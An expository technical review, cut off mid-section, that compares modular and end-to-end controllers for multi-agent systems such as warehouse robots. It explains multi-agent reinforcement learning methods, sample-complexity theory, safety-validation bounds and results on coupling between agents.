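# Modular and end-to-end policies for controlling many agents: the arguments and the evidence

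## What modular and end-to-end mean when one system controls many agents

Multi-agent control is the problem of deciding what several machines or programs do at the same time when they share a task. The agents may be warehouse robots, drones, trains, units in a video game or language models that split a piece of work. The system that produces all their actions is the controller. Engineers build controllers in two styles, modular and end-to-end, which researchers usually present as rivals. A modular controller consists of parts, or modules, that each do their own job and pass information to one another through interfaces. An interface is a fixed form for that information, such as a target position, a route or a text message. An end-to-end controller learns its whole job from the final outcome, often as a single network that turns sensor readings directly into actions.

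Suppose ten robots work in a small warehouse whose floor is divided into square cells. Orders arrive all day, and for each one a robot has to fetch a shelf and bring it to a packing station. At each time step, every robot moves one cell left, right, up or down, or stays put, and no two robots may end up in the same cell. One network trained on completed deliveries could control all the robots (an end-to-end design), or separate parts could assign orders, plan routes and drive motors (a modular design). The question is which design works better as the ten robots become a thousand and take on more jobs, such as recharging or keeping clear of people. The designs can also be compared by how much training data each needs, how easily the people who run it can understand it, and how well it copes when something changes.

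Researchers call the movement part of this problem multi-agent path finding. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (2019) defines the classical version, in which each agent either waits or moves to an adjacent position at each time step. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2026) uses these rules on a grid, where an agent can wait or move in one of four directions. Real machines move less freely, so *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (Nagai and Okumura, 2026) adds turns on the spot that take several steps, acceleration and braking, and a rule against rear-end collisions.

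### Why the number of robots matters

A policy is the rule, usually a trained network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. For one robot with five possible moves, the policy has to score five options. Ten such robots have 5^10 = 9,765,625 combinations of moves, which together make up the joint action space. A network with one output per combination would need nearly ten million outputs for ten robots and about 95 trillion for twenty. A network that scores each robot's moves separately needs only 50 outputs for ten robots and 100 for twenty. *Data-Efficient Multi-Agent Spatial Planning with LLMs* (2025) describes the same growth for a fleet that picks up passengers and concludes that finding the best policy becomes intractable, so designers must settle for a good one.

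This saving makes it harder to coordinate the agents. Suppose two robots face each other across a single free cell. A policy over joint actions can put half its probability on "left goes, right waits" and half on the reverse, so the robots never collide. If each robot instead chooses independently, with even odds of going or waiting, they collide a quarter of the time and both wait another quarter. A convention such as "left goes first" solves this case if both robots can recognize the situation.

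*An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) describes a middle way, in which the controller picks a move for one robot, then for the next given the first, and so on. The options then add up to 50 instead of multiplying to ten million. The robots stay coordinated, but because each choice depends on the earlier ones, they need a central computer or a reliable radio link. The ten million figure is therefore a reason to avoid listing every combination, but not by itself a reason to avoid central control.

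Most policies are trained by reinforcement learning or imitation learning. In reinforcement learning, the agents act and receive a numerical reward, and the policy is adjusted to increase the total reward they can expect. Imitation learning fits the policy to the recorded decisions of an expert, which may be a person or a slow but capable planning program. Cooperative teams usually share one reward, which here is the number of deliveries made across the whole floor. A shared reward makes it hard to tell which robot or module was responsible for a rise in deliveries. This is called the credit assignment problem.

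Partial observation makes control harder. A robot in the grid problem of *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* receives only the cells within a fixed radius and a coarse direction to its target. One observation may not be enough to act on, so a policy often uses the robot's whole history of observations and actions. Amato counts the possible policies for four agents with four actions and five observations each, over histories of ten steps. If each agent acts on its own history, the count is a number with about 23.5 million digits. If a central controller can base every action on all the agents' histories, the number has about 2 × 10^28 digits. The larger set includes every policy in the smaller one, so its best policy is at least as good, but a training method has far more policies to search through.

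### Three choices behind the word "modular"

One design choice is whether a single policy receives all the observations and chooses every robot's actions (centralised execution) or each robot chooses its own actions from its own observations (decentralised execution). An essay on drone teams, Interconnects' *Flexible Centralization in Multi-agent Learning & Control*, describes engineering problems with both. A central planner must stay in contact with every drone, and its computation grows quadratically or worse with the number of drones. Decentralised drones need policies that work with any number of neighbours and with intermittent communication links. The essay favours a mixture, in which a central planner directs drones that are far apart and drones covering the same ground communicate with each other. The distinction between centralised and decentralised execution also depends on communication.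 Amato notes that if communication is free, instant and noiseless, agents can pool their observations at every step, which turns the problem into one that a single controller could solve.

Separately, a designer can divide the work itself by function, into assigning orders, planning routes and driving motors, or by time scale. In a hierarchical policy, a slower upper level picks goals or skills and a faster lower level carries them out. "Go to aisle seven" may take forty ticks for one robot and twelve for another, so the ten robots will not always need new instructions from the upper level at the same time. Teams of language models often have a similar upper level, an orchestrator agent that divides the work, assigns it to sub-agents and combines their results. The parts are rarely independent. *The Combined Problem of Online Task Assignment and Lifelong Path Finding* (2025) points out that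 task assignment depends on the path finding that follows and also affects it: the robot nearest to a shelf may be stuck in a queue, and sending another one there makes the queue longer.

*Scaling Up Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large Agent Teams and Long-Horizon Tasks* (Geng, Pateria and colleagues, 2026) sorts systems into four classes according to whether the team has managers above its workers and, independently, whether each agent's own policy has levels inside it.

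The remaining choice is whether the parts learn together, and this is where people most often confuse the terms. Most of the terms come from research on self-driving cars. Stanley, the Stanford car that won a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005, ran on around thirty software modules, according to *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020), which contrasts such pipelines with systems that treat everything from sensor to steering as one learning task. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) keeps that contrast and uses "end-to-end" to mean that a single learned module replaces all the others. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls the term "increasingly overloaded", because many systems now called end-to-end have plenty of internal structure. Its definition deliberately includes those systems, as long as the final driving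 objective shapes the learned parts.

*Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) has the clearest scheme, which distinguishes three designs instead of the usual two: modules built separately, modules trained jointly, and a monolithic network. *MIND-Stack* (2025) is a small example of joint training. Its localisation module, which estimates the vehicle's position, learns from errors in the vehicle's control, and people can still read the estimate it passes to the control module. End-to-end training means adjusting every learned part of a controller together based on the final outcome. "Monolithic" refers instead to the controller's structure, a single network with no designed internal divisions. If a comparison changes both the training method and the structure, its results cannot show which change made the difference.

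### Four controllers for one warehouse

The monolithic network receives the position of every robot and every open order and returns a move for each of the ten robots. It may score all 9,765,625 combinations of moves, produce five scores for each robot, one per move, or choose moves for one robot after another. Training adjusts the whole network based on completed deliveries.

Alternatively, every robot can run a copy of one smaller network. Each copy receives only what its robot observes and returns five scores, and all ten copies have the same weights. This is parameter sharing, which *Revisiting Parameter Sharing in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) traces to work by Tan in 1993. It is appealing because one network gets ten robots' worth of experience at every time step. The copies behave differently because they observe different things. To make them differ more, designers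 often add an identity tag, a row of ten digits that are all 0 except for a 1 in the robot's own place. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* (2023) uses such a tag because shared weights can make simulated footballers play too much alike. The tag lengthens with the team, as *Parameter Sharing with Network Pruning for Scalable Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes, so a ten-digit tag cannot identify an eleventh robot.

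These robots act separately, but they can be trained together using information they will not have later. Amato describes this approach, centralised training with decentralised execution, as the most common in the field. One family of methods trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how well the team will do. In the notation of *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), robot i draws its action from a policy π_i(· | o_i), which depends only on its own observation o_i, while the critic may compute Q_i(s, a_1, …, a_N) from the full state s and every robot's action. The critic is dropped when training ends, but until then it can help with credit assignment. A method called COMA holds the other nine robots' moves fixed and averages the critic's scores for the five moves robot i could have made, weighting each by how likely robot i's policy was to choose it. It then subtracts this average from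 the critic's score for what the team actually did, which gives an estimate of the difference robot i's own move made.

Another family of methods learns a value for each robot's own moves and combines the ten robots' values into one for the team. VDN adds them. QMIX allows any combination in which a rise in one robot's value never lowers the team's. With either method, the team value is highest when every robot takes its own highest-valued move, so the search covers 50 values instead of 9,765,625. Neither method can exactly represent the team value for the two robots facing one free cell, because going is good for one only if the other waits.

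In a pipeline of separately built modules, one module assigns orders, another plans collision-free routes, and a third turns routes into motor commands. Each module has its own objective. The assigner might minimise travel distance, the planner the number of steps, and the motor controller the deviation from the route. Some modules may be learned networks and others hand-written programs. None of them receives a training signal from completed deliveries.

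The fourth controller keeps the division and adds that signal. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (2026) describes a real example for robots that receive a new goal whenever they reach the old one. At each time step, a network uses the map and current traffic to score moving and waiting at each location. A route computation combines these shared scores with each robot's goal and a preference for shorter paths. A last stage adjusts the resulting probabilities where several robots compete for the same cell. Training sends corrections from the outcome back through the last two stages into the network, which works because every stage uses quantities that can change by small amounts. An assignment such as "robot four takes order twelve" is all or nothing, so a designer who wants to train an assigner this way has to soften the decision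 into probabilities or let the assigner learn by trial and error.

| Controller | Who chooses the moves | Divided by function | What the learned parts train on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monolithic network | One network for all robots | No | Deliveries |
| Shared network, one copy per robot | Each robot | No | Deliveries |
| Separately built pipeline | Central planner | Yes | A separate target for each module |
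| Divided controller trained end to end | One central system | Yes | Deliveries |

A system can also be divided across agents, with each agent trained separately, without any modules inside the agents, as when ten robots each train their own network and exchange no information. Hierarchies add more options. Geng and colleagues count nine ways to train and run a two-level policy, because each level can be centralised in both training and execution, decentralised in both, or centralised only in training.

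### What "scales better" can mean

The claim that one design scales better than another can mean any of five things. The most direct is that it achieves higher throughput (the number of goals the whole team completes per time step) when both designs have the same computing budget. Studies often equalise something other than compute. *Boosting Studies of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning on Google Research Football Environment* gives every method the same number of simulated steps, which equalises experience but can favour a large network that uses more compute at each step.

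Sample complexity is the number of training examples a method needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated confidence, for instance an error below 5 per cent in at least 99 of 100 training runs. It may matter more than compute when the training examples come from real robots.

Computing time per step also matters, because a move that arrives too late for its time step is useless. Copies of a policy on separate robots can run in parallel, but when the robots' surroundings overlap, the copies process the same map and traffic repeatedly. *Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* gives this waste as the reason for computing one field for all agents.

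Scaling can also mean that a design transfers to team sizes not seen in training. A network whose 50 outputs control ten robots cannot command an eleventh. A shared network without identity tags can run on any number of robots, though testing is needed to determine whether it still performs well when they are more crowded.

The last meaning concerns sub-tasks rather than agents. If the robots must start recharging, engineers can add a charging module to a pipeline and adjust the assigner, whereas they would have to retrain at least part of a monolithic network. Geng and colleagues likewise distinguish adding agents from lengthening the task. They warn against measuring difficulty by the number of agents, since much depends on how strongly the agents' actions affect one another. For example, a hundred robots in an open hall may be easier to control than ten in a narrow corridor.

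Legibility and robustness also need measures. A readable interface is only partial evidence of legibility, because people can misread it or the downstream module may make little use of it. In a stricter test, engineers try to predict the controller's next move, or find a planted fault, from what they can inspect. In another, researchers change the message at an interface, such as the target cell, and check whether the robot changes course to match. For a network with no interfaces, researchers can train a small auxiliary model to read a quantity such as the robot's intended destination from the network's internal activity. If this succeeds, the information is present, but researchers need a further intervention to show that the network acts on it.

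Brittleness is a large loss of performance after a small change, such as a failed robot, a different team size or an unfamiliar opponent. The natural comparison is with the loss that the change makes unavoidable. If ten robots make 100 deliveries an hour and one breaks down, a drop to about 90 would be ordinary. A drop to 40 would mean that the other nine depended on the broken robot, or that it stopped in an aisle and the controller could not route around it.

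## Theory: how much data each design needs as agents and sub-tasks multiply

Engineers divided complex systems into parts long before anyone trained a neural network, and the classic account of why this works comes from the economist and artificial-intelligence pioneer Herbert Simon. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he argued that complex systems that last tend to be nearly decomposable, meaning that the components within each part interact strongly while the parts interact only weakly with one another. He gave the example of a building with solid walls between rooms and flimsy partitions between the cubicles in each room. If the temperatures start out uneven, the cubicles within a room even out in hours, while the rooms take days. Each room therefore behaves almost independently over a short period, and over a long period the other rooms affect it only through an aggregate such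 as their average temperature.

An interface depends on that long-run property. A route planner can work from a short summary of the motor controller's behavior, such as a top speed, if the omitted details hardly affect the route. In the ten-robot warehouse, robots at opposite ends of the floor barely affect each other over the next few time steps, but a jam at the packing station eventually affects all of them.

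Simon's idea gives a reason to expect that dividing a problem reduces the number of training examples needed, but it doesn't quantify the reduction. Several groups have since proved results that do, each for a different kind of weak coupling. All of these results concern idealised learners, and in each the reduction shrinks or disappears as the coupling gets stronger.

### Proving that a controller rarely fails

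Suppose the warehouse's owner will accept one collision with a person in a billion trips. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2016) points out that checking whether a finished controller is this good is easier than training it, but still takes a lot of data. Let ε be the acceptable failure rate, and suppose engineers only want to tell a controller that fails at rate ε or less from one that fails at rate 2ε or more. A controller with a failure rate of 2ε fails on average once in 1/(2ε) examples, here once in 500 million trips. Engineers who watch far fewer trips than that will probably see no failure from either controller, so validation takes at least on the order of 1/ε examples.

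Training takes more examples, roughly V/ε according to standard learning theory, where V is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a class of candidate rules is. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the rules in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no answers.

A modular system can avoid the 1/ε data requirement if a failure requires several things to go wrong on the same input. In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's driving example, an accident happens only if the system misses a vehicle and that vehicle is in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead. They assume that a vehicle directly ahead is no harder to detect than one elsewhere, because it is close and because unusual vehicles appear more often at the side of the road. The risk is then at most the product of two probabilities, which engineers can measure separately. A radar detector alongside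 the camera adds another factor to the product.

In general, let z_1, …, z_T be the failures of T safeguards. Each z_t is c-approximately independent of the earlier ones if P(z_t | z_1, …, z_{t−1}) ≤ c · P(z_t), which means that the failure of the other safeguards raises the chance of this one failing by at most a factor of c. It follows that

P(all T fail) ≤ c^T · P(z_1) · P(z_2) · … · P(z_T).

With three safeguards that each fail once in a million examples, and c = 1.1, the bound on the system's failure rate is 1.1³ × 10^-18, or about 1.3 × 10^-18. If a safeguard never fails in m random examples, its own failure rate is at most 4 ln(1/δ)/m, where δ is the chance that this limit is wrong. To show with 99 per cent confidence that all three safeguards fail at most once in a million examples, engineers need about 23 million examples without a failure, which is a feasible number to collect.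 Validating a failure rate of about 10^-18 by testing the system as a whole would take on the order of 10^18 examples.

All of this depends on c. If all three sensors look through the same dusty window and always fail together, the joint rate is 10^-6, the same as with a single safeguard. Even if the failures overlap only partly, because a power fault disables all three safeguards once in a billion examples, the joint rate is at least 10^-9, about 750 million times the calculated bound.

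Engineers cannot learn this from the 23 million examples, either. To check that a second safeguard still works when the first has failed, they need perhaps a million such cases, and at one failure per million examples, collecting them takes 10^12 examples. They can switch a sensor off on purpose, but this does not reproduce the dust or fog that would also have affected the other sensors. They therefore have to get the value of c from knowledge of how the parts fail.

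The product also requires redundancy, in the sense that any one working safeguard prevents the accident. Most pipelines have the opposite arrangement, since a delivery fails if the assigner, the planner or the motor controller fails, and the chance of failure then grows with every module. When Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua move from one sub-module to the whole system, they add too. If g_j is the failure of sub-module j (one that prevents collisions with vehicles, say, or one that protects pedestrians), and all the sub-modules work together at least half the time, then

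P(system fails) ≤ 2 · [P(g_1) + … + P(g_k)] + P(system fails | every sub-module works).

Adding protected agents barely increases the sum in this formula. A thousand robots with three such safeguards each would contribute less than 3 × 10^-15. The argument is weakest at the last term, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe as covering events beyond the designer's control, such as a tyre exploding, and assume is close to zero. In a warehouse, that term would also cover cases in which every module meets its specification and the robots still collide, for instance because the planner's routes leave no room for braking. Without further assumptions, showing that the term is below ε takes on the order of 1/ε examples of the whole system, as many as validating an end-to-end controller.

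So the argument supports independent safeguards more than modular control. The same bound would hold for three monolithic networks, each able to stop a robot by itself, if their failures were nearly independent, but it would not hold for a pipeline without redundancy. The paper, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, contains proofs but no experiments, so it gives no measured value of c.

### Learning a task with many inputs

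Those calculations assume the modules already work. The data needed to train a module depends largely on how many numbers it has to take into account. Ten robots, each with two coordinates for its position and two for its target, give a network 40 numbers. A crude learner that splits each number into ten ranges and stores an answer for every combination would need 10^40 entries. If the right decision depended only on pairs of robots, each pair would involve eight numbers and need 10^8 entries, so the 45 pairs would need 4.5 billion in all. That is still a lot, but each further robot would add entries only for its own pairs instead of multiplying the whole table by 10,000.

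Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, derive a version of this for neural networks. They compare a monolithic network, which processes all m dimensions of the input together, with a modular one of the form

ŷ(x) = (1/√K) · [ŷ_1(Û_1ᵀx) + … + ŷ_K(Û_Kᵀx)].

Here x is the full input and ŷ_j is module j, itself a small network. The matrix Û_j reduces the m input numbers to b numbers, which are all that module j receives. Dividing by √K keeps the scale of the output the same when the number of modules, K, changes. The task's correct answer must have the same form, a sum of functions that each depend on only b combinations of the inputs. VDN imposes a similar sum by adding up the robots' values.

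In this model, the number of examples a monolithic network needs to reach a fixed error grows exponentially with m. For a modular network, that number does not depend on m once there are more training examples than adjustable parameters. It depends instead on how hard it is to learn functions of b inputs, and b stays small as the task grows.

Two features of the derivation limit what it can show about controllers. To make the mathematics tractable, Boopathy and colleagues treat a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, and they describe the target by a formula in which the number of ways it can vary rises exponentially with m. Earlier research on learning in high dimensions supports that formula, but it makes the exponential growth an assumption of the model. The linear treatment also merges the modules' parameters into one sum, so K drops out of the final error formula.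 The result therefore applies to wider inputs and doesn't show how much more data is needed when a module is added.

The result does not apply to a task that cannot be written as a sum. For example, no sum of functions of pairs can exactly represent a corridor that jams only when three particular robots enter it together.

Even on tasks of the right form, a modular network did not always beat a monolithic one. Boopathy and colleagues compared the two on artificial functions made of sine waves, where they could set the number of dimensions. The ordinary modular network, starting from random weights, did worse than the monolithic one. Its modules had to learn which combinations of inputs to respond to, and ordinary training was poor at finding them. On a nonlinear variant with five dimensions and five modules, the ordinary modular network did better, with an average test error of 0.56 compared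 with 1.30 for the monolithic one.

Boopathy and colleagues then added a step before training. For any proposed set of module inputs, they calculate the smallest weights that reproduce the training data. They reasoned that the wrong inputs would need larger weights, so their method adjusts the inputs to make those weights as small as possible, then trains the whole network. This cut the error on the nonlinear variant to 0.39 and gave the best results on both the original sine task and a task in which the network categorizes each of several small photographs that have been combined. Contrary to the theory, the amount of data needed still rose with the number of dimensions. They attribute this to the difficulty of training modular networks with many inputs.

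All the networks in these tests were trained on the final output, so the tests compare structures and don't directly test separate training. A further check gives some evidence on that question, because the method worked better when training on the final output could keep adjusting the modules' inputs than when those inputs stayed fixed. An engineer who knows what a module needs, such as the speed and next cell for a motor controller, can supply those inputs directly instead of searching for them, but nobody knows the right inputs in advance when the division of a new task is learned.

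### Labels for every step or only for the result

Separately built modules train on intermediate labels, such as good routes, whereas a network trained on deliveries learns only from whether the parcel arrived. The most precise results on how much intermediate labels help come from research on language models, which write out a chain of intermediate steps before giving an answer.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies how to learn an unknown rule f that reads a string of symbols and produces the next symbol, which is added to the end of the string. The same rule then reads the longer string, and so on for T steps, and the last symbol is the answer. In one kind of training the learner sees each starting string with only the final answer, and in the other it sees all T steps. In both cases, the learner is tested on predicting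 the final answer for a new string.

With final answers only, they proved that the number of examples needed grows at most in proportion to T times the VC dimension of the rules. Some classes of rules really are that hard. For any VC dimension D and any T, there is a class for which fewer than DT/2 examples leave the learner wrong at least a quarter of the time, with probability at least 0.8. With every step visible, they reduced the dependence on T to a logarithm. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, then removed it entirely. For every class with a finite VC dimension, they showed that

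(C/ε) · [log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)]

fully labelled examples are enough to reach error ε with confidence 1 − δ, where C depends on the class of rules and not on T.

An example from their proofs shows where the difference comes from. Each rule in the class contains a hidden, endless sequence of 0s and 1s. If the string so far matches the start of the sequence, the rule produces the next digit, and otherwise it produces 0. Suppose the sequence begins with T zeros and the digits after that can be anything. Starting from j zeros, the rule produces digit j + T on its T-th step, so the starting strings of one to T zeros end on digits T + 1 to 2T. A learner that sees only final answers learns one of these digits per starting string. A learner that sees every step learns all of them from the single run that starts with T zeros, because that run produces each of those digits in turn.

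Final-answer training does not always need so much data. Hanneke and colleagues constructed classes for which the number of examples needed grows with T at almost any rate between constant and linear, such as the square root of T. If the class contains a finite number N of rules, Joshi and colleagues' bound is (2/ε) · [ln N + ln(1/δ)], which does not depend on T. A network with a million 16-bit weights has at most 2^16,000,000 different settings, so the bound is about 440 million examples for a 5 per cent error, however long the chain. When the VC dimension is infinite, the amount of data needed can change abruptly with T. Hanneke and colleagues describe one such class that needs no examples when T is even, because every rule in it then gives the same answers, but is impossible to learn when T is odd, even with every step labelled.

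Computation may matter more than data here. Joshi and colleagues studied rules that take a weighted sum of the last d symbols and output 1 if it passes a threshold. Training on the steps and training on only the final answers can both learn these rules from a number of examples that does not depend on T. When the steps are visible, finding the right weights is a linear programming problem, which computers solve efficiently. But no algorithm can learn the rules from final answers alone in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, if a standard cryptographic assumption holds. They call this gap in computation perhaps the biggest advantage of training on the steps.

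The advantage comes from intermediate supervision rather than from modular design, because both kinds of training use the same single rule as the learner and differ only in the labels. A monolithic network could have the same advantage if engineers trained it to output its planned route along with its moves. Intermediate supervision also requires T labels for each fully labelled example. For robots, a simulator or a slow planning program can often produce these labels, but the routes are only as good as the planner.

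The other limit is that the chain repeats one rule. This fits a shared policy that drives a robot for a thousand time steps, since every step repeats the same job, but not a chain of assigning, routing and driving, which are different jobs. Joshi and colleagues note that if each step may follow a different rule, the data needed must grow linearly with T, even when every step is labelled. Ten new kinds of sub-task then need about ten times as much data as one, while repeating a known sub-task ten times as often may need no extra data.

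*Provable Hierarchical Lifelong Learning with a Sketch-based Modular Architecture* (Deng, Fryer and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar figure for tasks that build on one another. Each of the N tasks has its own labelled examples and may use the outputs of up to d previously learned tasks. If learning one task, given the outputs it uses, takes at most M examples, and the tasks form ℓ levels, the total is on the order of ℓ · M · N examples. Learning the simple tasks first can make it feasible to learn a compound task that is believed to be too hard for any efficient method to learn directly.

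However, errors build up from level to level. Deng and colleagues allow an error of (2dC)^L · ε at level L, where C is a constant that reflects the training method's sensitivity to wrong labels. If d = 2 and C = 1, the error allowed at level three is 64 times the error at the bottom, so keeping the top-level error to 1 per cent requires bottom-level modules that are wrong less than 0.02 per cent of the time. Computation also grows faster than data. Unless an engineer specifies which earlier modules a new task needs, the system tries every combination of up to d of them, and the number of training updates rises with N^(1+d) instead of N.

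When the rule does repeat, dividing the task can even reduce the number of labels needed. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that may choose which intermediate states to ask about. Labelling every state in a chain of length T takes T labels. The paper's algorithm cuts the chain into short pieces, learns to predict the state in which a short piece ends, and joins the pieces to predict longer ones. The number of labels it needs grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of T.

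They also consider learning by trial and error, starting from a model that already solves short pieces some of the time. If the full task has 20 pieces and the model gets each one right half the time, independently, it solves the full task about once in a million attempts. Checking only the final outcome would therefore almost never give it a success to learn from. Their method requires the starting model to be reasonably good only on the short pieces. The proofs assume that the same deterministic rule applies at every step and that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. A robot's position alone would not be enough if the other robots' movements also affected where it went next.

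### Teams in which distance weakens influence

None of these results includes the number of agents as a variable. The difficulty with a team is that the value of one robot's move may depend on the situation of every other robot. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems* (Qu, Wierman and Li, 2019) shows how to avoid this when agents directly affect only their neighbours in a network. In the paper's model, an agent's next state depends on its own action, its own current state and its neighbours' current states. Each agent receives its own reward and chooses actions based on its own state, and the aim is to maximise the average reward across the team. A reward that arrives t steps in the future is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is less than 1.

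The important quantity is Q_i, the total future reward that agent i can expect, given what every agent is doing now. Written out as a table, Q_i has an entry for every combination of states and actions across the whole team. Now change the states and actions of only those agents that are more than κ links away from agent i. Qu and colleagues prove that Q_i changes by at most

c · ρ^(κ+1), with ρ ≤ γ < 1.

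The reason is that influence crosses at most one link per time step. A change κ + 1 links away cannot reach agent i for κ + 1 steps, and from then on discounting multiplies every reward by γ^(κ+1) or less. This gives ρ = γ without further assumptions. If each agent's situation soon looks the same wherever the system started, ρ is smaller still. In this setting, ρ measures Simon's weak coupling between distant parts.

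Each agent can therefore keep a much smaller table, which covers only the agents within κ links (its κ-hop neighbourhood). In Qu and colleagues' algorithm, agents exchange information within this neighbourhood during training and act alone afterwards. With κ = 0, each agent learns by itself. A larger κ reduces the error, but the table grows exponentially with the number of agents in the neighbourhood.

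In a line of agents that each have three possible states and five possible actions, each agent has 15 state-action pairs. A neighbourhood that reaches κ links in both directions contains up to 2κ + 1 agents, so the table has up to 15^(2κ+1) entries.

| Layout | ρ | κ | Error factor ρ^(κ+1) | Agents in the neighbourhood | Table entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line | 0.3 | 2 | 0.027 | 5 | 15^5 = 759,375 |
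| Line | 0.9 | 20 | about 0.11 | 41 | 15^41, about 1.7 × 10^48 |
| Square grid | 0.3 | 2 | 0.027 | 13 | 15^13, about 1.9 × 10^15 |

When influence fades quickly, an ordinary computer can store the table, and its size is the same whether the line has ten agents or ten thousand. When influence fades slowly, a table covering 41 agents is too large to store, and the error factor is still four times as big. Reducing that factor to 0.027 would take κ = 34 and roughly 10^81 entries. On the grid, which is closer to a warehouse floor, the table is too large to fill by experience even when influence fades quickly. If every agent is linked to every other, the neighbourhood is the whole team, so there is no saving.

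Long tasks raise ρ, so the error factor shrinks more slowly as κ grows. With γ = 0.9, a delivery 40 steps away counts for about 1.5 per cent of its value, so a designer would want γ closer to 0.99. If the fading comes from the discount alone, an error factor of 0.1 then requires κ = 229. The final guarantee also multiplies the error factor by several constants, including 1/(1 − γ)^5, which equals 100,000 at γ = 0.9. The theorem shows that the error falls exponentially with κ, but not that it is small for any particular warehouse.

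The algorithm also approaches only a stationary point, a set of policies that small adjustments cannot improve. A very different set might do much better. The model's network of links is fixed, whereas robots change neighbours as they drive. Traffic lights and radio transmitters, two of the applications that Qu and colleagues discuss, fit the model better because they stay in place.

### Replacing the product of actions by a sum

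Another group of results needs no network of neighbours and deals with the number of joint actions directly. These results come from the theory of Markov games, in which several agents act in a shared environment and each may have its own reward. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, compare methods that can query a simulator for any situation and any combination of actions. Let S be the number of states, H the number of time steps in a game, A_i the number of actions of agent i, and ε the accuracy required. The direct approach estimates what happens after every combination of actions and then computes a solution. Its data requirement, ignoring logarithmic factors, is

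S · H^4 · (A_1 × A_2 × … × A_n) / ε².

Researchers call this exponential growth with the number of agents the curse of multiagency. An algorithm called Q-FTRL replaces the product with a sum:

S · H^4 · (A_1 + A_2 + … + A_n) / ε².

For ten robots with five moves each, the factor drops from nearly ten million to 50. Chen and colleagues also give a lower bound in which this factor is only the largest single A_i (here 5), and they conjecture that future algorithms can reach it. An earlier method, V-learning, already achieves that dependence on the number of actions but needs more data as games get longer.

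The saving is possible because each agent only has to estimate how good its own five moves are against what the others currently do, rather than the value of every combination of moves. Each agent gradually shifts probability towards the moves that have done well, and the algorithm directs its simulator queries to the situations that matter for this process.

This process leads to an equilibrium, which may not be the best outcome for the team. In a Nash equilibrium, the agents choose independently and none can gain by changing only its own policy. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the agents may coordinate through a shared random signal, and none can gain by deciding in advance to ignore the joint plan. Q-FTRL finds a Nash equilibrium when two agents have exactly opposed interests, and a coarse correlated equilibrium in games with more agents or mixed interests.

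Suppose two robots can make deliveries only if they choose the same aisle. They make ten deliveries if both choose the wide aisle and four if both choose the narrow one. Both choosing the narrow aisle is an equilibrium of either kind, because a robot that switches alone reduces the total to zero. An algorithm that returns this plan therefore meets its guarantee, even though the robots make 60 per cent fewer deliveries than they could.

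No algorithm can close that gap for every task. If exactly one of the 9,765,625 combinations of moves earns a reward, trying the others gives no clue about which one it is, so finding it takes millions of attempts for a central controller and for separate learners alike. A method can find the best joint action from less data only if the task has structure to exploit, such as rewards that add up across robots or influence that fades with distance.

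Recent work extends the saving to systems that must tolerate an inaccurate simulator. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, has each agent judge a plan by its worst result over all environments within a set distance of the simulated one. Earlier guarantees for this standard version of the problem required data in proportion to the product of the action counts. Wang's algorithm needs on the order of

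S · A_max · H^5 · D^4 / ε^4

examples, where A_max is the largest number of actions that any agent has. D is the smaller of H and 1/r, with r the size of the allowed mismatch (the agent with the largest D sets the value). The powers of H, D and 1/ε are higher than in the older bound, so the new bound is better only when the product of the action counts, divided by A_max, exceeds H²D³/ε². With 100 time steps, D = 10 and ε = 1, that threshold is ten million. Ten robots with five moves each fall short of it, at about two million, and twelve robots pass it, at about 49 million. Wang's result also concerns coarse correlated equilibria. For Nash equilibria in games with many players and mixed interests, the number of samples can still grow exponentially with the number of players.

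All of these formulas also contain S, the number of states of the whole system. Ten robots on a floor of 100 cells can stand in about 6 × 10^19 different arrangements, without counting their orders and targets, and each added robot multiplies that number by nearly the number of cells. Adding the agents' action counts instead of multiplying them does not slow this growth. The neighbourhood tables of Qu and colleagues address it by leaving out the states and actions of distant agents, but this works only where those agents' influence fades quickly enough.

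## Theory: what interfaces lose and what joint training costs

The savings described so far depend on weak coupling between the parts, and anyone who designs a fixed interface assumes in advance that the coupling is weak. The designer decides what one module will pass to the next, and any other information is lost, even if it would have been useful. There are good arguments against fixed interfaces on these grounds, but each has a reply that affects how much weight it deserves.

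### What a message leaves out

Suppose a traffic module watches two lanes in the warehouse and reports each one to the route planner as "blocked" or "free". Both lanes are blocked, but one will clear in 1 step because its robot is about to drive off, while the other will stay blocked for 19 steps because its robot has broken down. The planner receives the same message whichever lane is which, so it has to guess, and it waits 10 steps on average. If it had also received the robots' speeds, it could have chosen the right lane and waited 1 step.

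This is an instance of the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory. Let Y be the right answer (here, which lane to take), C everything the sender knows, and M a message computed from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how many bits of uncertainty about Y disappear when C is known. The inequality is

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M).

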